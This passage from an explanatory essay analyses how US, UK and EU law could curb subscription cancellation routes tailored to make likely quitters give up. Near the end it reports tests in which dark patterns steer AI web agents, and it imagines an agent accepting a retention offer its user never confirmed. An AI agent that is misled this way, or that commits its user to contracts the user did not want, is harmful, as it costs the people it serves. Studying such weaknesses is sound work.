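The simplest case against the company would rest on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, the American statute behind both the Amazon and Uber cases, which requires online sellers to provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges. The FTC would have to show that Dan's six screens aren't simple, but not why the software gave them to him. The company might reply that 98% of its customers have a very simple mechanism, but Dan can't use a page he never sees. Amazon could say that its extra pages helped customers understand their options. A company that tailors its pages loses that argument, because letting Ruth cancel from one page shows that cancelling doesn't require six.

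The statute sets no maximum number of steps, and Amazon's settlement did not resolve whether Iliad was simple. In October 2024, the FTC adopted a rule that would have made cancelling at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before most of it was due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. The court did not rule on the idea itself. The FTC started over in March 2026. New York City's subscription rule has applied since October 2026.

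Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 suits Dan's case better. It requires companies to let subscribers leave in a straightforward way, without steps that aren't reasonably necessary for ending the contract. Ruth's single page would be good evidence of what is necessary. But in 2025 the government delayed these subscription rules until autumn 2026 at the earliest. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) warns that companies selling in both Britain and the EU would have to follow two detailed sets of subscription rules, on different timetables.

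On November 11, 2026, the European Commission published a draft Digital Fairness Act to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law since 2005 on how businesses may treat consumers. The directive left each member state to write its own version. The *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would carry over the directive's main rules into a single law that applies directly in all 27 countries, and add new rules for digital markets.

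The proposal would bar companies from making a contract harder to end than to sign up for. Online sellers would need a cancellation function that is easy to find and always available, with a label like "terminate the contract here", according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026). Companies would have to send reminders before renewals and get express agreement before a free trial turns into a paid contract. A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that customers could also end an automatically extended contract at any time on short notice, so missing the deadline on an annual plan would cost them less.

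Sign-up is a good standard for judging the length of cancellation because companies want sign-up to be short. A route like Iliad, several times longer than Prime's sign-up, would clearly fail. But a company could still tailor cancellation within that limit. If signing up takes four screens, it could give Ruth one screen to cancel and Dan four. Someone who would pay $8 to skip a screen would get through three screens to save $30, but would give up if there were four. To help that person, a regulator would have to prove something other than excessive length.

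### Proving that it changes an average person's decision

Under the directive now in force, a regulator usually has to show that a practice is likely to make the average consumer decide differently. Giving up counts as a decision, because the directive's definition includes keeping a product and choosing not to act. The proposal would clarify that continuing to use a service also counts (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). The directive also lists "onerous or disproportionate" barriers to ending a contract among the signs of an aggressive practice, so the EU has had a rule against obstructive cancellation procedures for two decades.

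The difficulty is that the well-informed, observant person whom European courts imagine as the average consumer might well get through six screens.

However, when a practice targets a particular group, the regulator can judge it by its effect on the average member of that group. Here the company's software selected the people most likely to give up, so the average member may well do so, and the regulator could use the log to help prove it. The company could object that "people who give up" isn't a group, because every practice would fail the test if the group were defined as the people whose decisions it changes. The regulator would answer that the company picked these customers out before they reached the first screen. No court seems to have decided between these arguments in a case like Dan's.

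A separate test protects people whose infirmity, age or credulity makes them particularly vulnerable, if the company could have foreseen this. The test does not list tiredness. The proposal would add any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that circumstances, as well as fixed categories, can make someone vulnerable. The wider test would probably cover a recent widow, but it might still exclude Dan, because a late shift is hardly a grave circumstance.

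The European consumer organization BEUC proposed a larger change in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which asked lawmakers to redefine the average consumer to reflect everyone's potential vulnerability online, much as Helberger and colleagues recommend. A regulator could then argue that any ordinary person is sometimes exhausted, without having to put Dan in a special group.

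A regulator doesn't have to prove that a blacklisted practice affected anyone, because the practice is unfair regardless. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) counts 52 blacklisted practices in the proposal, ten of them dark patterns. William Fry's summary of the additions includes "onerous steps to change a choice". If that covers changing the choice to subscribe, the regulator would only have to show that Dan's steps were onerous.

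Article 25 of another European law, the Digital Services Act, already bans deceptive and manipulative interfaces, but it would be little help to Dan. It applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, and a service that streams its own films isn't one. It also excludes practices that the 2005 directive or data protection law already covers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that Article 10 of the new proposal would close both gaps by applying similar wording to every business with an online interface.

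### Proving that the company exploited a weakness

The EU's AI Act comes closer to describing what the software does. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The first ban covers systems that distort behavior even if nobody intended them to, although Beltrán (2026) summarizes it as covering techniques intended to do so. According to the Commission's guidelines, a system may pick up manipulative techniques in training. A company therefore couldn't defend itself just by showing that nobody had told the software to look for tired people.

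Both bans require significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it, and losing $30 probably isn't enough. Dan's tiredness isn't on the list of vulnerabilities. The vulnerability ban would fit better if the software had learned to recognize disabled customers by how long they spent on each page, and if giving up meant losing something like a medical benefit. A hand-written rule such as Uber's 48-hour cutoff probably wouldn't count as an AI system.

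Under a more general test in American law, the FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The company's own predictions would help the FTC show that the injury wasn't reasonably avoidable. Normally a company can argue that a customer could have avoided the loss by persisting, but this one had predicted that Dan wouldn't. Ruth's page also makes it hard to claim that the six screens have benefits worth keeping.

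Tailored friction may escape enforcement because the total harm is smaller. The FTC can add up small losses across many people, but tailoring reduces the number of people harmed. Suppose 500,000 customers try to cancel each year. If all of them got six screens and a fifth gave up, losing $30 each, the total loss would be $3 million. If only 2% got the six screens and half of those gave up, the total would be $150,000. A regulator with a limited budget might reasonably pursue a larger case.

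### Proving that the company misused data

Data protection law applies however small a person's loss. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and its British counterpart, predicting someone's behavior from their records is profiling. The company needs a legal ground for profiling, must tell people about it, and must use their data fairly and for purposes compatible with the original ones. It would probably claim a legitimate interest in keeping customers. The regulator would have to weigh that against Dan's interests, and Dan could hardly have expected the company to use his abandoned refund form to make his subscription harder to cancel.

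People can also object to profiling, though only if they know about it. A stricter rule limits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but a few extra screens would rarely have effects that serious.

If a regulator wins a case under data protection law, the company has to stop using its predictions about each customer, but it can comply by giving everybody six cancellation screens. A cancellation rule can remove these obstacles, but the company can still keep its customer profiles.

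The legal scholar Philipp Hacker argues in *Manipulation by Algorithms* for using unfair-practices law together with data protection and privacy law, since each can help fill gaps in the others. In Dan's case, a data protection authority could establish that the company scored its customers on how likely they were to give up, and a consumer authority could use this as evidence that the company had foreseen the effect of the long route. But the two agencies would have to cooperate on a case that either might consider minor.

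### The personalization rules and their gap

The Digital Fairness Act proposal's specific rules on personalization, Articles 12 and 13, cover only advertising and prices. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the company knows "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor, or if it uses sensitive data, such as health information. Article 13 would ban prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the company knows with the same certainty that the person is a minor or vulnerable.

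Parts of a cancellation page might count as advertising or pricing, but a longer cancellation route is neither. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, count promotional suggestions and recommendations as advertising. William Fry adds that this includes suggestions from chatbots. A discount based on a customer's profile could also be a personalized price, so Article 13 might apply if the software offered 20% off to vulnerable customers and 40% to others. It wouldn't apply if everyone got the same discount but Dan had to go through five more screens to cancel.

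Dan's six screens would therefore fall under the cancellation duties, the general ban on manipulative interfaces, and probably the blacklist. These rules apply whether or not a design is personalized. If the company kept his route just within the cancellation limit, the general ban would be the main rule left, and the regulator would have to show that the design was likely to deceive or manipulate people or otherwise distort their decisions. Another article would ban interface designs and other conduct that undermine the new duties. It might apply to a company that showed the required button but had a chatbot urge selected customers to stay before they could press it.

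The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, though the ban wouldn't have mentioned obstacles. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 doesn't include the ban.

For practices other than cancellation, the proposal relies heavily on settings. Adults could switch off features that simulate personal relationships and encourage excessive use, which might include a companion's pleas when a user says goodbye. This would help only people who change the default. Games couldn't sell minors a way to progress, but the summaries mention no such ban for adults. Customers who couldn't solve a problem by other means could ask for a human. Dukes and Zhu's complaint desk would already meet that requirement because its first-level agents are human, even though they have no authority to pay.

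### The incentive not to know

The reasonable-certainty test depends on what a company knows about each person, and both articles add that companies needn't process extra data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. Without this provision, a company might demand proof of age from everyone or start collecting medical information to show that it had checked. techUK's *The Digital Fairness Act*, a summary by the British technology trade association, observes that the rules seem to focus on data that companies already process.

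But a pricing model can exploit vulnerable people without identifying them. Suppose a company has 10,000 customers, 1,000 of them vulnerable, and its model raises the price for the 2,000 who seem least likely to object. If 700 of those 2,000 are vulnerable, each customer in the group has a 35% chance of being vulnerable, which is far from reasonable certainty. Yet vulnerable customers are nearly five times as likely as others to be charged the higher price, and a company that studied its results could be almost certain of that pattern.

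The test may even penalize companies for trying to treat vulnerable customers well. A company that records which customers are recently bereaved, so that its staff can treat them gently, knows that they are vulnerable and breaks the rule if its pricing software charges them more. A rival that deletes such notes may charge the same people more without breaking the rule, because its software can find them through other data, just as Williams and colleagues' chatbot found its susceptible users by their favorite color. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to delete such notes by applying the test to patterns that a company could see in its own results. This would require no new information about individuals if someone else supplied the comparison data.

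techUK objects to a different kind of uncertainty. The pricing rule uses the new wording about misfortune and grave circumstances, and techUK complains that the Commission hasn't clarified what these include. Both problems may be real. An honest company can't tell whom it must protect, and a less scrupulous one has a reason to avoid finding out.

### Getting the evidence

Whichever rule applies, someone has to find out that Dan's route differed from Ruth's. Article 34 of the proposal would let courts and regulators order a company to produce evidence of how a practice works and how it affects consumers. Trade secrets would stay protected, but refusing to provide the evidence could count against the company. This is probably the most useful part of the proposal against tailored obstacles, because it would give courts and regulators access to logs that can't be obtained through fake accounts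 or volunteers.

But an order can only produce records that exist. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) had asked for more before the proposal came out. It wanted companies to keep design logs, run fairness tests and show users how nudges are personalized. A log of cancellation routes would cost little for a company that already trains software on those records. The think tank CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) argued that duties should depend on the risks of each business model, to avoid overburdening companies without a problem. The two positions are compatible if the duty to keep logs applies only to companies that let software choose the cancellation route.

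The Commission itself would enforce the law in the largest cases, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. According to William Fry, such a case must harm consumers in at least two thirds of member states (18 of 27) that together hold at least two thirds of the EU's population, and small and medium-sized companies are exempt. National authorities would handle a case against a subscription service that operates in only ten member states.

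DIGITALEUROPE (2025), the technology industry's European trade association, disputes the need for new rules. It told the Commission that the problem was uneven enforcement and that duplicate requirements would burden companies that already comply. Dan's case partly supports this argument, because the existing directive already covers onerous barriers to leaving. But better enforcement wouldn't settle whether he counts as an average consumer, and enforcers would still need access to the logs.

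Sibony and colleagues welcome much of the proposal but criticize it for focusing too much on digital practices. The Commission could add new dark patterns to the blacklist by itself, but not new offline practices. They want that power to cover the whole list. Otherwise, a company that can no longer make customers click through six screens might move its obstacles to a phone line, where new tricks could take longer to ban.

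If such negotiations take 17 months, which A&O Shearman estimates is about the average, the new rules would start to apply in about the spring of 2029, a year after the proposal enters into force. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes that year as a short time to redesign so many websites, while Legal 500 describes it as an unusually long time for companies to prepare.

### Four remedies compared

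Lawmakers could try to protect Dan by regulating the predictions made about him, the length of the cancellation process or the unequal results between customers, or by giving him software that cancels for him.

| Remedy | What the regulator has to show | How Dan could still fail to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the targeting | A prediction about Dan determined his route | Everyone gets six screens |
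| Cap the friction for everyone | His route exceeds the limit | He gets a route just within the limit, or a chatbot that pleads |
| Require equal outcomes | People like him fail to cancel more often than others | The company makes cancelling equally hard for all |
| Let software cancel for him | That the company blocked the software, if it did | The software accepts an offer or gets stuck |

**Banning the targeting** addresses what people find most objectionable about Dan's treatment, but it is the hardest remedy to enforce. The regulator needs the company's records and has to work out what the software responded to, which may seem as innocent as the type of phone. A ban on individual predictions would also miss rules based on dates or hours. A company that can't tailor may instead give everyone the long route, as in the day and night example when half of cancellations came at night. A ban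 makes more sense for prices, advertising and conversation, where lawmakers can't easily limit the number of steps.

**Capping the friction** requires much less proof. An inspector with one account can count the screens, and the company's reasons don't matter. The inspector might still miss the long route, since Dan could be one of very few people who get it, but any customer who recorded it would have evidence of a violation. The company couldn't defend itself with Ruth's recording. A cap also covers uniform sludge, which the real cases suggest is much more common. The British rule on insurance renewals similarly caps prices.

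A company can respond to a limit on the number of steps by making each step more tedious, so a rule that requires a permanent "cancel now" link would be harder to get around. Neither rule would do much about a companion's pleas.

**Requiring equal outcomes** would catch a route that looks short but still stops some people, such as a page that doesn't work with a screen reader. But a company could comply by making cancelling harder for the people who now manage it. If 90% of customers like Ruth finish cancelling and 50% of those like Dan do, it could make the rates equal by adding screens for customers like Ruth. Lawmakers would instead need to compare each group's completion rate with the rate on a simple route. The company would give a one-page route to a random sample of the people it expects to give up, and the completion rate among the rest could be at most a few percentage points lower.

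That comparison needs a lot of data. If 90% of people finish on the simple route and 85% on the company's usual one, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 680 people on each route. A company with 1,000 cancellations a month, 2% of them by people like Dan, would need more than five years to collect that many. Equal outcomes are therefore a realistic test only for very large companies or for larger groups, such as people over 65. Many groups' members would also have to be identified, which brings back the problem of collecting sensitive data.

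**Software agents** would reduce the effort of canceling. If Dan can tell an agent to cancel and then forget about it, the number of screens hardly affects his effort. An agent doesn't get tired at midnight, so the company would gain nothing by predicting when Dan does.

The law is starting to accommodate such agents. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes an August 2026 ruling in which an American appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity's Comet, an AI agent that shops for its users. On the evidence it had, the court held that, under a federal computer crime law, the person directing the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. By the same reasoning, a company might find it hard to treat Dan's cancellation agent as an intruder, though the ruling concerned shopping and only one statute.

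Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act proposal would govern software agents that make contracts for consumers. When consumers first used an agent, they would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain ones (such as those above a set price), or none, and they could change this setting later. If the agent's provider was paid for proposing a contract or had another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever the setting.

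These duties mostly concern buying. The proposal defines an automated system as any software that takes actions with legal effects for its user, which would seem to include ending a contract, but the confirmation rules apply to contracts that the agent proposes. Those rules could still matter on a cancellation page. Suppose Dan's agent is cancelling a subscription and is offered half price for a year. Dan would probably see the offer first if he had chosen to confirm every contract, but if he had chosen to confirm none, the agent could accept it and he might learn about it from his bank statement. The conflict-of-interest rule might also need to cover failing to act, because a streaming company could pay an agent's provider to keep its subscriptions in place.

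Agents are also easy to mislead. In the 2025 tests of web agents described earlier, a single dark pattern worked 41% of the time. If each of Dan's six screens had one and the agent's chances were the same on each, it would avoid all six only about 4% of the time. *DECEPTICON* found that dark patterns steered agents to the outcome the designer wanted in more than 70% of its tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models were more susceptible, so the problem may not go away as models grow.

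Those tests understate how well an agent can cancel, because it can check whether the charge has stopped and try again. Dan's main difficulty was that each attempt wore him out, and an agent can make 20 attempts overnight. However, a misleading page could keep it from recognizing that it has failed. A company might also detect agents, let them through quickly and keep the obstacles for customers who cancel by hand. Those customers would probably include many of the people who find new software a hassle.

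The cancellation function in the European proposal would make agents far more reliable by giving them only one clearly labeled button to find. A cap on friction would therefore help customers whether or not they use agents.
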